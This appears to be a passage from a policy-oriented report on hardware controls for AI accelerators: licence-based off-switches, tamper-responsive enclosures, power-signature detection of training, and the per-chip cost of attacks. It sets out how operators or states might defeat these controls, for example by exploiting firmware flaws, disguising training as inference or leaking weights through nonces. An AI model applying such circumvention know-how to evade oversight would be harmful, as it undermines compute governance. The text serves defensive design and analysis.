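Petrie would also mix several kinds of block, so that one flaw could not unlock the whole chip. Some blocks would build their nonces from a serial number and a counter instead of random noise. Others would use no cryptography. Each of these would share 10,000 secret bits with the authority, and a valid licence would contain the 50 bits specified by the nonce. With monthly renewals and a few restarts, a chip might use about 100 such licences in five years. These would reveal up to 5,000 bits, half of the secret,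 so this kind of block becomes less secure as it ages.

The drawback of the embedded design is that nobody can change the authority's public key once the chip is made, because the key is part of the wiring. In the firmware version, the manufacturer can replace the key with an update if a thief obtains the matching private key. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches, which would limit the damage from one theft, and requiring several parties to approve each licence.

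### How long a licence should last

A shorter licence lets the authority stop a chip sooner after deciding to, which leaves the operator less time to finish something first. In their 2024 interim report on FlexHEG, Petrie and colleagues suggested requiring an update every three months, with the interval adjustable. DeepSeek's main training run for V3 took less than two months, so an operator who broke an agreement just after an update could train a model of that size before the chips stopped. Three months is a reasonable interval for distributing new rules and security fixes, but it is too long for halting a training run.

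Very short licences make the operator dependent on the authority's servers. Petrie suggests licences lasting several days, which would leave time to repair a failed connection or to send new licences by satellite or on a storage device. Shorter licences also have to be signed more often. In the example with a million chips, 1,000 blocks per chip and two renewals a day, the authority would have to sign about 23,000 licences per second. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect approvals to be automatic under normal conditions, with refusals only in cases such as a chip that has moved to a prohibited country.

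Nvidia faces a milder version of this choice with the licences for its virtual GPU software, which lets several virtual machines share one GPU. If a virtual machine loses power without shutting down properly, the licence server holds its licence for seven days before another machine can use it. Nvidia (2025) advises customers who often have this problem to choose a shorter borrowing period. The only harm there is a shortage of licences, whereas a regulator that issues seven-day licences has to accept up to seven days of forbidden computing before a licence expires.

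The firmware version has another constraint, which favours longer licences. To stop the operator from reusing a licence, the chip needs a permanent record of the ones it has used. The safest place for this record is the chip's eFuses, microscopic fuses that it can burn but never restore. Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them to spare. If each licence burned one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses could run continuously for five years only if its licences lasted at least 18 days on average. With 20 fuses, the minimum would be three months. Restarts would use up the fuses sooner, because a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current licence and has to begin a new one.

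For chips without enough protected memory, Petrie instead proposes that the chip generate a new request, containing random data, each time it starts. The chip then needs no record of old licences. The 2025 design uses this method in its main type of block, so it can use daily licences without running out of fuses.

An authority can also give trusted operators longer licences than others. It can extend a licence at any time by issuing another, but a decision to shorten one takes effect only after the operator has used up the current allowance. If the authority has doubts about an operator, it can issue smaller allowances instead of refusing a licence. This would partly address the objection of Ma and Forzani, who describe shutting down a whole chip as disruptive and suited only to threats that are certain and severe.

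### Clocks, counters and saved allowances

The simplest licence would expire on a fixed date. To enforce it, the chip would need a clock that the operator could not set back and that kept running while the machine was unplugged. O'Gara and colleagues list real-time clocks and a secure power source among the components that hardware controls may require.

Petrie's 2024 design measures a licence in clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they roughly track how long the chip has been in use. The paper's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last 5.8 days on an H200 running at 1,980 MHz.

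An operator can make the cycles last longer by slowing the clock. At 780 MHz, the same licence would last almost 15 days. This would not help much with training, but in Ma, Afzal and colleagues' tests, writing short texts barely slowed at that speed, so the operator could generate about 2.5 times as much text per licence. A meter that counted the ticks of a separate, fixed-speed clock would prevent this. Petrie notes that AI chips probably contain several clocks and suggests comparing them to detect tampering.

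Al Ramiah and colleagues instead describe a budget measured in floating-point operations. This is a suitable way to limit the size of a training run, but a poor way to restrict a service that generates text, because the chip does little arithmetic for each token, so the budget would last a long time.

These counters all run only while the chip is working, so an operator could save up permission to use after the authority refuses to renew it. In the firmware version, the operator could keep some licence files unused. Petrie proposes that, before issuing more, the authority require a signed record from each chip showing that it has used its earlier licences. Saving is harder in the embedded version, because each licence is issued in response to one particular nonce. But the block adds every new licence to its remaining allowance, so an operator who renewed often and computed little could still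 build up a reserve. The authority could prevent this by refusing requests that arrive faster than a chip could have used its last licence, or the designer could cap the allowance.

The two versions also differ in what happens to a stolen chip. Thieves have to unplug it. This erases everything an embedded block has saved, so the chip needs a new licence before it can do any work. A chip with the firmware version would lose only the rest of its current licence, and any unused licences in its permanent memory would still work.

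### Reaching sites without an internet connection

Military and other high-security data centres often have no network connection to the outside (an air gap). A licence can still reach them because it is only a small file. Petrie suggests that the operator could send a list of chip numbers by email or through a web portal, and Al Ramiah and colleagues mention delivery on physical media. Nvidia's software licences already work in a similar way. Nvidia instructs customers with disconnected sites to download the licences from its portal and upload them by hand to a server inside the data centre.

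With the firmware version, almost all the data travels into the site. The embedded version must also send fresh nonces out of the site for every renewal. Petrie puts this at about 10 kilobytes and acknowledges that operators may worry about leaks. At 16 bytes per nonce, a chip with 1,000 blocks would send out 16 kilobytes, and one with 10,000 blocks 160 kilobytes. A site with 100,000 of the larger chips would send out 16 gigabytes per renewal.

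Releasing these nonces is a problem for a secure site because random numbers look exactly like encrypted text. If someone had secretly altered the blocks during design or manufacture, the blocks could send out encrypted pieces of a model's weights in place of nonces, and the site's inspectors could not tell from the file. At 16 gigabytes a day, sending out the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 50 days. To detect such alterations, Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits.

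### Intel's pay-to-unlock processors

Intel has sold recent generations of its Xeon server processors with features that only a licence could turn on, under a programme called On Demand or Software Defined Silicon. According to TechSpot, the features included circuits for moving and analysing data, balancing workloads and creating protected areas of memory. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite On Demand as a precedent for licensing AI chips and, according to Ansari's summary, the RAND paper does too.

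A large manufacturer has shipped processors with dormant circuits and activated them later with a licence, which is a useful precedent for the technology. But the licence only added optional features, so a customer who didn't pay still had a working server and no reason to attack the lock with laboratory equipment.

Intel On Demand, which charged customers to unlock extra processor features, is a discouraging commercial precedent. Ansari's April 2026 survey still describes it as commercially viable, but Intel had archived the project's public code on 10 November 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* treats this as the end of the programme. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* adds that Intel left the feature out of its Xeon 6 processors and removed the web pages about it, and suggests that its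 unpopularity was the likely reason. Customers who disliked paying for extra features would presumably object more strongly to a licence that could shut down the entire chip, so manufacturers are unlikely to add one unless a government requires it or offers something in return. Petrie suggests letting manufacturers, in exchange, export chips that the rules would otherwise keep out of a market.

### Still a paper design

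The embedded off-switch is still only a design. Petrie gives circuit sizes and an outline of the layout but no manufactured block or test results, and Ansari still found no working prototype seven months later. The signature checker and random number generator are established designs, so the uncertain part is fitting thousands of the blocks into a modern accelerator, which Petrie expects to complicate the physical layout. A design flaw in the blocks could also stop chips whose operators have valid licences.

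Accelerators built without the blocks would keep running without a licence until their owners replaced them. The firmware version could work on some of those older chips, but only if their operators installed the update. For chips that are already privately owned, Petrie proposes making the update compulsory where the law allows it, or a condition of the warranty and of easy approval for future purchases. None of these measures would persuade smugglers to install it, since their chips have no warranty.

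## How well do these controls hold against an operator who owns the hardware?

An operator who owns the accelerators can open the machines, swap parts and experiment for months. The controls would probably hold against a company that has to hide its cheating, but a state that cheats openly could probably defeat them. Nobody knows how much an attack would cost per chip, and for most purposes that cost matters more than whether an attack is possible.

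### Who might attack, and what restrains them

The first three adversaries in the table come from Petrie and Aarne. The fourth is the main threat Petrie wants the embedded off-switch to resist.

| Adversary | What it can afford | What restrains it |
|---|---|---|
| A company that breaks domestic rules in secret | A few trusted employees, purchased information about firmware flaws, tampering with a small number of chips | Whistleblowers and random inspections |
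| A state that breaks a treaty in secret | Hundreds of specialists, and perhaps a role in designing or making the hardware | Foreign intelligence services, random inspections and tamper-evident packaging |
| A state that breaks a treaty openly | Thousands of experts, and a systematic process for modifying chips | The difficulty and cost of the work |
| A secret project outside any government | About $1 billion and strong hardware expertise | The need for secrecy, and the number of chips it has to unlock |

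If inspectors examine chips at random, a company can tamper with only as many as it could plausibly report as lost. Petrie and Aarne expect it to prefer firmware flaws that it could pass off as accidents, and to involve very few people. But their own example, the Volkswagen emissions scandal, suggests that a company can keep a secret among more people. Dozens of employees helped make technical changes that let cars pass emissions tests they should have failed, and the deception lasted for years. It came to light after outside researchers measured emissions on the road instead of in a laboratory, which is a good argument for using sensors that the operator does not control.

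A state that cheats in secret has better equipment than a company, and if it helped design the control, it may have left a subtle weakness to exploit later.

The number of chips an attacker needs depends on its goal. A spy who wants a model's weights may have to open only one chip, but an operator who wants to train without a licence needs thousands. Petrie therefore aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and by that standard a laboratory that unlocks a single chip has not defeated the control. At the speed that B200s sustained in Asad and Grunseid's training tests, 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 18 days.

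No public evidence settles whether a state could practically tamper with accelerators at scale. Ansari thinks that even states would find it "economically implausible" to modify thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about sabotage during design or manufacturing, which could affect a whole production run. Petrie and Aarne think an openly hostile state that found a hardware weakness could set up a process to exploit it across many accelerators, depending on the success rate, the equipment available and the time each chip takes.

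### Where each control is weakest

A block on communication fails if the accelerator has even one uncontrolled path, and a slow path is enough if the operator uses low-communication training. The enclosure therefore has to surround every connector that the interlock does not cover.

Power limits are weakest where the circuits that apply them are outside the protected boundary. The voltage regulators are on the board and the management controller is elsewhere in the server, so an enclosure around the chip alone would leave both within the operator's reach. A designer could enclose the whole board, or build the limit into the chip, as Ma and Forzani propose.

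Licences depend on firmware and signing keys. Secure boot makes firmware harder to replace, but Petrie and Aarne say it does not fully resist physical attacks. The embedded off-switch avoids this problem because its checks are built into the circuits. It still relies on the authority's private key, and anyone who stole that key could issue unlimited licences without touching a chip. Petrie recommends keeping the key in certified hardware security modules, which can sign messages without releasing it.

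Ansari doubts that a security block can stay as small as 40,000 transistors once its designers add protection against information leaks and deliberately induced errors. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that such protection takes up considerable space. The objection is fair, but even if each block were five times as large, 10,000 of them would take up only 2.5% of an H100's transistors.

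#### Training that looks like something else

Some rules would allow inference but restrict training, which gives the operator a reason to disguise training as inference. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether an inspector could use a chip's power draw to tell the two apart. They clamped a sensor around the power cables of one H200 and recorded five seconds at a time while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their detector distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

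The four tested methods of disguising training slowed it by 28% to 69%, so an operator would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips to keep the original pace. Each disguise was tested against a detector that had learned only from the other three. The detector caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but caught the fourth only 48–88% of the time until an additional rule raised this to at least 98%.

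These results are encouraging, but the researchers tested only one accelerator and devised both the disguises and the rule. A well-funded operator would have more time to look for a fifth disguise. The sensor matters as much as the detector, because the operator's software reads the chip's built-in power sensors and can report false values or replay old ones. An inspector's own sensor avoids this, but somebody has to install it on site and protect it from tampering.

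#### Chips that escape the control

Building the control into the accelerator's own die removes the risk that smugglers divert accelerators before anyone attaches a guarantee processor. The remaining danger is that someone sabotages the design. O'Gara and colleagues point out that as a chip becomes more complex, it gets harder to attack, but a hidden weakness also gets harder to find.

Chips made before the control was introduced don't have it. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Petrie and Aarne, the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips grows about 2.3-fold a year. If that growth continued and every new chip had the control from a certain date, the older chips would supply about 8% of the total three years later. By then there would probably be too few of them to compete at the frontier, but an operator could still use them for a training run of any fixed size, such as 10²⁵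 FLOP, as easily as before.

### Enclosures that reveal or resist a breach

Whether a measure is "tamper-proof" depends on the attacker. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to defeat it, and tamper-resistant if defeating it is too expensive for some attackers but not all.

A tamper-evident enclosure is the easiest kind to build. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. Attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but doing so unnoticed across much of a data centre would be difficult.

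Random inspections are good at detecting large-scale tampering. Suppose an operator has opened 10,000 of its 100,000 accelerators. An inspector who examines 44 at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one that has been opened, because the chance of missing every time is 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1%. If the operator has opened only 100, the inspector needs to examine about 4,500 for the same chance. Both calculations assume that the operator presents every chip and that a breach always leaves a visible trace.

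A tamper-responsive enclosure needs sensors that work all the time. The usual design embeds a fine, winding conductor in the walls and measures its resistance or its capacitance (its ability to hold charge). Cutting or moving the conductor changes the reading. Another method fills the enclosure with radio waves and checks whether their reflections change, though the prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite had been tested only with metal probes. Designers can add sensors for radiation, laser light, abnormal voltage and rapid temperature changes. Several sensors should be able to trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot stop it by disabling one.

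The sensors need a battery so that they keep working when the machine is unplugged, including during shipping. In the 2024 design by Petrie and colleagues, losing battery power also triggers the tamper response, because otherwise an attacker could wait for the battery to run down. This means that a faulty battery could destroy a law-abiding operator's accelerator.

#### A key that depends on an intact wall

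A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a secret key by measuring tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce. If it measures the mesh that surrounds the chip, damaging the mesh changes the measurements, and the chip can no longer derive the right key. This protects the chip even when it is unplugged, without a battery.

A PUF could miss a fast attack because it takes seconds to derive its key, while active sensors respond in milliseconds. O'Gara and colleagues describe a circuit that combines the two. It measures the mesh to derive the key when the chip starts, then monitors the mesh and deletes the key if anything changes.

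Losing the key protects secrets better than it prevents further use of the chip. The loss stops the chip from working only if the key unlocks something the chip needs to run, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker who obtains that firmware once might be able to use it on every opened chip, and a single dishonest employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

### Destroying the chip before the attacker can use it

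Wiping the keys and memory is enough to stop an attacker who wants data. Stopping an attacker who wants to keep using the accelerator requires disabling it faster than they can disable the control. Petrie and Aarne compare three ways of doing this.

Embedded antifuses seem the most precise. An antifuse is a tiny component that starts out disconnected and becomes permanently connected when it receives a high voltage. The response would work as follows:

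1. The sensors detect a breach or a loss of power.
2. The enclosure's circuits erase the secret keys.
3. Capacitors near the chip release stored energy, so the response works even if the attacker has cut the power.
4. This energy sets thousands or millions of antifuses throughout the accelerator.
5. The multiplication circuits and other essential parts, which work only while their antifuses are unset, stop permanently.

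The chip's designer has to build the antifuses in from the start, so this method cannot protect existing accelerators. The 2024 interim report also left open whether an attacker with automated equipment could repair the antifuses quickly.

A second method uses larger capacitors to send a damaging voltage through critical parts of the chip. It is better suited to retrofits because it does not require changes to the accelerator's die. The third method electrically ignites a thin layer of heat-producing material on the chip. This would leave little doubt that the chip no longer worked, but it is experimental and could create safety problems in the factory.

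All three make false alarms expensive. If each accelerator's enclosure gave one false alarm per century on average, a cluster of 16,000 accelerators, the number Meta used for Llama 3, would have 160 false alarms a year, and the operator would lose 1% of its chips annually. This would have added about 24 interruptions to the 466 that Meta counted over 54 days. Such a low false alarm rate might be tolerable, but nobody has shown that an enclosure around a hot accelerator can achieve it.

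### Getting 1,200 watts through the wall

Secure enclosures have protected cryptographic hardware for decades. FIPS 140-3 is the US government's security standard for such devices, and level 4 is its highest rating. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices rated level 4, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. This record is hard to interpret because the makers publish little about their defences. Rival states that had to trust the same enclosure would probably want to know much more.

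These devices produce far less heat than an accelerator, which makes their designs difficult to reuse. If the enclosure wall lies between the chip and its cooler, all the heat has to pass through the wall. The temperature difference across it is

ΔT = P · L / (k · A)

where P is the chip's power, L is the wall's thickness, k is how well the material conducts heat and A is the chip's area. The 2024 interim report worked this out for a 700-watt chip with an area of 820 square millimetres behind 2 centimetres of copper. The difference was 42 °C, so with the outside at 20 °C the chip would reach 62 °C.

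At 1,200 watts, the same wall and area would give a temperature difference of about 73 °C and a chip temperature of 93 °C. Blackwell spreads its heat over a larger area, which would lower both figures. A wall 2 millimetres thick would cut the difference to about 7 °C but leave very little room for a sensing mesh.

The alternative is to put the cooler inside the enclosure, which then needs a way to let the heat out. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest openings filled with metal-coated foam, which lets air through but blocks any straight path for a tool. Radio sensors could detect tampering with the foam. For liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through the wall, or a sealed loop inside could transfer its heat to a second loop outside. The sealed loop seems safer because no opening leads to the chip, but a leak or a failed pump inside would be hard to repair.

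AI companies have their own reasons to want some of this protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for shielded racks and for accelerators that keep a model secure even when somebody physically attacks the hardware. Companies that fear theft could pay for much of the engineering. But those companies would be guarding the enclosure, whereas an enclosure that enforces usage rules has to withstand tampering by the operator who guards it.

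### What happened to restrictions already in use

In 2021, Nvidia introduced its Lite Hash Rate limiter to roughly halve the speed at which some gaming cards mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum. By May 2022 the limiter had failed completely, although the miners who wanted to remove it had far fewer resources than a state. It had no secure enclosure, so its failure is only weak evidence about flexHEG. It is stronger evidence that controls consisting only of firmware and software can be defeated when the customer owns the chip.

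Confidential computing is a more serious test because its makers designed it to withstand skilled attackers. SecurityWeek reported that in 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines broke the newest versions from Intel and AMD, then used those breaks to defeat the process by which Nvidia GPUs prove they are in a protected state. Intel (2025) responded that its product is not meant to prevent such physical attacks, and AMD took the same position. That is reasonable when a cloud company can be trusted to secure its own machines, but AI governance needs controls that work even when that company is the one trying to evade them.

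This finding weakens verification as well as enforcement. If a regulator renews licences based on evidence from the host processor, an operator who can forge that evidence can get genuine licences for forbidden work. Petrie and Aarne had warned in April 2025 that such evidence was probably not secure against a sophisticated actor with unrestricted physical access.

Outsiders also find it hard to check Nvidia's part of the system for other weaknesses. A 2026 analysis, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, describes that part as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

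There is no comparable public test of a tamper-responsive enclosure around an AI accelerator. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues thought it was unclear whether states could defeat the best enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne had concluded that states can probably defeat the best ones available today, at a cost per device that is difficult to estimate.

### What an attack would cost per chip

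An attacker first pays to find a method and buy equipment, then pays again to apply the method to each chip. If F is the fixed cost, N is the number of chips and c is the additional cost of each one, then

cost per chip = F / N + c

Suppose that developing an attack costs $100 million and applying it costs $5,000 per chip. Both figures are invented for illustration.

| Chips unlocked | Share of the fixed cost | Additional cost | Total per chip |
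|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $5,000 | $105,000 |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| 100,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $100 | $5,000 | $5,100 |

A large fixed cost protects well against a small operator but hardly at all against one with a million chips. Against a state, the protection depends almost entirely on c, which Petrie and Aarne could not estimate.

The attacker will compare this total with the price of ungoverned chips, which lack the control. If those cost $30,000 each, again an invented figure, an operator that already owns governed chips would save money by unlocking them only if it needed more than 4,000. Petrie's billion-dollar project could spend $100,000 on each of its 10,000 chips, but it would have no reason to do so while it could buy ungoverned ones for $30,000. Making the enclosure even harder to break therefore gains the regulator little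 until ungoverned chips become scarce.

#### When attempts fail

A tamper response raises the attacker's costs by destroying the chip whenever an attempt fails. Suppose half of all attempts fail and each destroyed chip was worth $30,000. For every chip it unlocks, the attacker then pays for two attempts ($10,000) and loses one chip ($30,000). If the attacker unlocks 10,000 chips, each one's share of the fixed cost adds $10,000, bringing the total to $50,000 per chip. However many chips the attacker unlocked, the cost would not fall below $40,000 per chip, so buying ungoverned chips would always be cheaper. An enclosure can therefore deter an attacker without being unbreakable, as long as attempts remain unreliable. Attackers improve with practice, however, and if only one attempt in ten failed, the cost of unlocking 10,000 chips would be about $19,000 per chip.

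Protection also depends on how many chips share an enclosure. If the same $5,000 opened a rack of 72 accelerators, the additional cost would be only about $70 per chip. A rack would have to be far more expensive to break into than a single-chip enclosure to give the same protection. Petrie's embedded off-switch is instead meant to raise c, the additional cost per chip, by making the attacker defeat thousands of circuits on every chip.

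A flaw in firmware can reduce c almost to zero, because the operator can apply the same change to every machine. The defender can respond with an update if the operator has to install it. New generations of chips also help if they fix the earlier weaknesses, because the attacker then has to pay much of the fixed cost again. O'Gara and colleagues assume that a new generation arrives about every two years.

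Time may be a tighter limit than money. If each chip needed eight hours on a specialised machine, ten machines running continuously would take about 11 months to process 10,000 chips. A state could buy more machines if it could find enough of them and enough people to run them.

### How much security is enough

Petrie and Aarne argue that a control only has to be hard enough to defeat that most operators would rather comply. Their historical example is weak. They say that surprise inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention made secret violations harder, but the convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons programme for years after joining.

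Ansari prefers the approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a state has diverted nuclear material. By this standard, a chip's protection should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and ensure that tampering by a state leaves evidence. Engineers could probably meet this standard much sooner than they could build an enclosure that withstands a state.

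But evidence alone would not stop a state that had openly abandoned an agreement. A tamper-responsive enclosure could still delay that state, because it would have to unlock its chips a few at a time and would lose some in the process. The delay would be useful only if other governments had already agreed how to use it.

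## Are several controls together harder to defeat than one?

Several controls are much harder to defeat than one if each could stop the forbidden use by itself and they share no parts. Both conditions are hard to meet on an accelerator. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues wrote that other methods could reinforce controls that block communication and throttle power, but did not say which methods or how much they would help.

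### Defeating all of them, or only one

Suppose an operator wants to train a model on 16,000 accelerators without permission. Either a block at the network cards or an expired licence would stop the run, so the operator has to defeat both. If the chance of defeating each is 10%, and success against one doesn't help with the other, the chance of defeating both is 1%.

A block on traffic between racks doesn't affect an operator who only wants to run a finished model inside one rack. The licence is then the only obstacle, so the chance of success is back to 10%.

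Controls that each restrain a different use cover more uses, but they don't make any single use harder to unlock. They also give the operator more chances to defeat at least one control. If three such controls each have an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

Two speed controls are an intermediate case, because defeating one restores only part of the chip's speed. But Ma and Forzani found that most pairs slow a chip less than expected from their separate effects.

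Even when the operator must defeat every control, adding controls raises the cost of an attack more slowly than it lowers these probabilities. Removing two equally tough controls costs at most about twice as much per chip as removing one, and less if opening one enclosure exposes both.

### How shared parts undo redundancy

Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the operator defeats something both controls depend on, such as the guarantee processor, the authority's signing key or the enclosure. The chance that both fail is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6% instead of 1%.

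| Number of controls, each failing 10% of the time | All fail, nothing shared | All fail, with a 5% shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

A third control barely helps here. Halving the shared risk would help more, bringing the figure for two controls down to about 3.5%.

The controls in FlexHEG share several parts. One guarantee processor can decide both when to block traffic and when to withhold permission to run, and one enclosure protects everything inside it. Petrie and colleagues also expect the battery that powers the tamper sensors to protect the clock, which time-limited licences may depend on.

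Safety engineers call such events common-cause failures, and the nuclear industry has measured them. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate the share of failure events that disabled several similar components. For pairs of motor-driven pumps, 1.07% of failure events disabled both. Each pump is involved in every shared failure but only half of the single ones, so about 2.1% of any one pump's failures are shared. If a pump fails once in 1,000 attempts, shared causes alone will disable both pumps about once in 47,000 attempts, whereas independent pumps would fail together once in a million. Among failure events with environmental causes, such as heat, debris or vibration, 3.47% disabled both pumps.

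These percentages probably understate the problem for AI chips, because pumps fail by accident, while an attacker would look for a weakness that the controls share. The guarantee processor also resembles another case in the same paper, a digital controller whose failure affects several systems at once. Ma, Zhang and colleagues recommend modelling that dependency explicitly instead of relying on the usual percentages.

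#### Choosing controls with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply this reasoning to deliberate attacks. They warn that claims of independence are rarely correct, since even programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs. For two defences A and B, they write the chance that both fail as

P(both fail) = Q_A · Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

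Q_A and Q_B are each defence's average chance of failing. The covariance is positive if the same attacks tend to defeat both, and negative if attacks that defeat one tend to fail against the other.

Suppose half of all attacks use software and half use physical tools. If two controls resist every software attack but each independently fails against 20% of physical ones, each fails 10% of the time overall, and both fail together 2% of the time. If instead one control fails only against 20% of physical attacks and the other only against 20% of software attacks, each still fails 10% of the time, but no single attack defeats both. A capable state could still use a different attack on each control, with a 4% chance that both succeed, but it would have to master two methods.

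This is a reason to pair a control that is hard to reach physically with one whose software is small and easy to check. Petrie applies the same idea within a single control by mixing different security blocks.

Another remedy, suggested by Petrie and colleagues, is to use three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and let the majority decide. If an attacker has a 10% chance of corrupting each one independently, the chance of controlling at least two is 2.8%. Requiring all three to approve would reduce the chance of unauthorised use to 0.1%, but one faulty or sabotaged processor could then stop the chip. Either way, all three run the same code for the rules, so a mistake in it would affect them all.

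### Strong links and weak links

American nuclear weapons are a precedent for combining barriers. Bombers carrying them crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968, scattering radioactive material. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) describes the standard that followed, which limits the chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident to one in a million. Proving that a single device meets this standard would require testing tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, more than the weapons programme would ever produce. Designers therefore place two safety switches, called stronglinks, one after the other on the path of the arming signals. Each needs a failure rate of only one in 1,000, which is much easier to demonstrate.

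A hot enough fire would destroy both stronglinks. The weapon therefore also contains a weaklink, a part that it cannot detonate without and that fails before the stronglinks do. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood) gives the example of a capacitor that melts at a fairly low temperature. By the time the stronglinks fail, the weapon can no longer detonate.

On an accelerator, the interlock and the licence check would be the stronglinks. The weaklink would be either antifuses that disable the chip or a key that the chip needs and loses when someone damages the enclosure. In either case, the chip must stop working before the attacker reaches the controls.

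The weapons designers did not always achieve the independence they wanted. They used two different types of stronglink, but Plummer and Greenwood report that they often lacked the space to give each its own weaklink. In the first generation, the capacitor was sometimes too far from the stronglinks, so a local hot spot could have broken a stronglink before the capacitor failed. The cables to the detonators also left the protected area, and a later design added a stronglink at the detonator. Accelerator designers could easily repeat these mistakes by placing tamper sensors too far from the chip or leaving a connector outside the interlock.

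The figure of one in a million comes from multiplying two failure rates, a step that Littlewood and Strigini distrust. Multiplying the rates is easier to justify for two mechanical devices of different construction than for two programs on one processor. The figure also describes accidents, not attacks by people who can learn from failed attempts.

### From a warning to permanent disablement

A system with several controls can begin with the mildest response and go further as the evidence improves.

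| Step | What happens | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | The operator has to explain a reading | One unusual measurement or a missing status report |
| Slow | The accelerators run at reduced speed | Two unrelated measurements contradict the operator's account |
| Isolate | The accelerators cannot exchange or export data | Signed records show an unapproved partner, or a run about to pass its limit |
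| Stop | The authority refuses to renew the licence | An investigation confirms the violation, or the operator obstructs it |
| Disable | The chip permanently destroys part of its own circuitry | Different kinds of tamper sensor detect a breach |

A single alarm is weak evidence of a violation because violations should be rare. Suppose an operator breaks a rule on one day in 1,000, and a detector catches 99% of violations but also raises a false alarm on 1% of days without a violation. When the detector raises an alarm, the chance of a violation is only 9%. If a second, independent detector of the same quality also raises an alarm, the chance rises to 91%. The second alarm adds no evidence if both detectors rely on the same faulty sensor.

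It therefore makes sense to issue a warning when either detector raises an alarm, but to take harsher steps only when both do. The warning also gives the operator a chance to respond. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a company that doesn't want to reveal its real work to clear itself could instead show a small, harmless program that triggers the same false alarm.

For some violations, the system should skip steps. If someone is copying a model's weights out of the building, it should block outgoing data immediately, because slowing the chips first would waste time.

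### When controls interfere with each other

Isolating a chip can unintentionally stop it if its licences arrive over the blocked network. If the licence has five days left and the investigation takes ten, the operator would lose five days of work, even though the isolation was meant only to contain the chip's results.

Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licences through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction, so that licences could enter a site but no data could leave it. This would not work for Petrie's embedded off-switch, which has to send out new random numbers before each renewal. An isolated site using the off-switch would need a narrow outgoing channel or somebody to carry the files.

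Isolation can also hide tampering. Petrie and Aarne propose that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that inspectors can investigate any that stop sending it. A network block that stopped these signals would make every isolated accelerator look suspicious, so inspectors could not tell from a missing signal which ones had been tampered with.

Cutting the power is riskier, because the tamper sensors then depend on their battery. In the 2024 flexHEG design, a shutdown that outlasted the battery would trigger the tamper response and could permanently disable every accelerator in the building. To prevent this, the sensors would need a separate power supply, or the authority would have to restore power before the battery ran out. Chips with the embedded off-switch lose their allowances in a power cut, so they could not restart if the network were still down when the power returned.

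If a chip's licence counts clock cycles, slowing the chip delays when it stops. Power caps would also change the power draw that Gargiulo and Kulp's detector uses to tell training from inference, so anyone combining the two would have to test the detector on capped chips.

### What false alarms cost

If each of 16,000 chips stopped by mistake once in ten years, the cluster would have 1,600 of these false trips a year, or about 4.4 a day. Meta's Llama 3 run already had about 8.6 interruptions a day, so false trips at this rate would raise the total to about 13. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the failure of one GPU may force the whole job to restart, so when one chip trips by mistake, the other 15,999 could also lose their recent work.

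If three controls each had separate false trips at this rate, they would cause about 13 a day by themselves. To keep false trips to a tenth of Meta's interruptions, each chip would have to average about 50 years between false trips. With three controls, each control on a chip would have to average about 150 years.

Better recovery software reduces the time lost to each interruption. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day and still spent 95–97% of its time on useful training. With eight GPUs per server, that is about nine interruptions a day. One false trip per chip per decade would add almost nine more a day. If failures caused all the lost time and each false trip wasted as much time as a failure, the share of time lost would roughly double, from 3–5% to 6–10%.

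Larger clusters can tolerate fewer false trips per chip. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 30 minutes. *MCCL* (2026) cites a similar figure for network links alone, even if each link lasts five years on average. A control that falsely trips once per chip per decade would add an interruption every 53 minutes in such a cluster. Three such controls would add one every 18 minutes.

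False alarms can also have a common cause. Meta's training speed varied by 1–2% over the day because midday heat affected the chips' clocks and voltages. Badly set temperature sensors could trip thousands of enclosures on the same hot afternoon. An operator might tolerate this if the chips only paused, but not if the sensors could disable them permanently.

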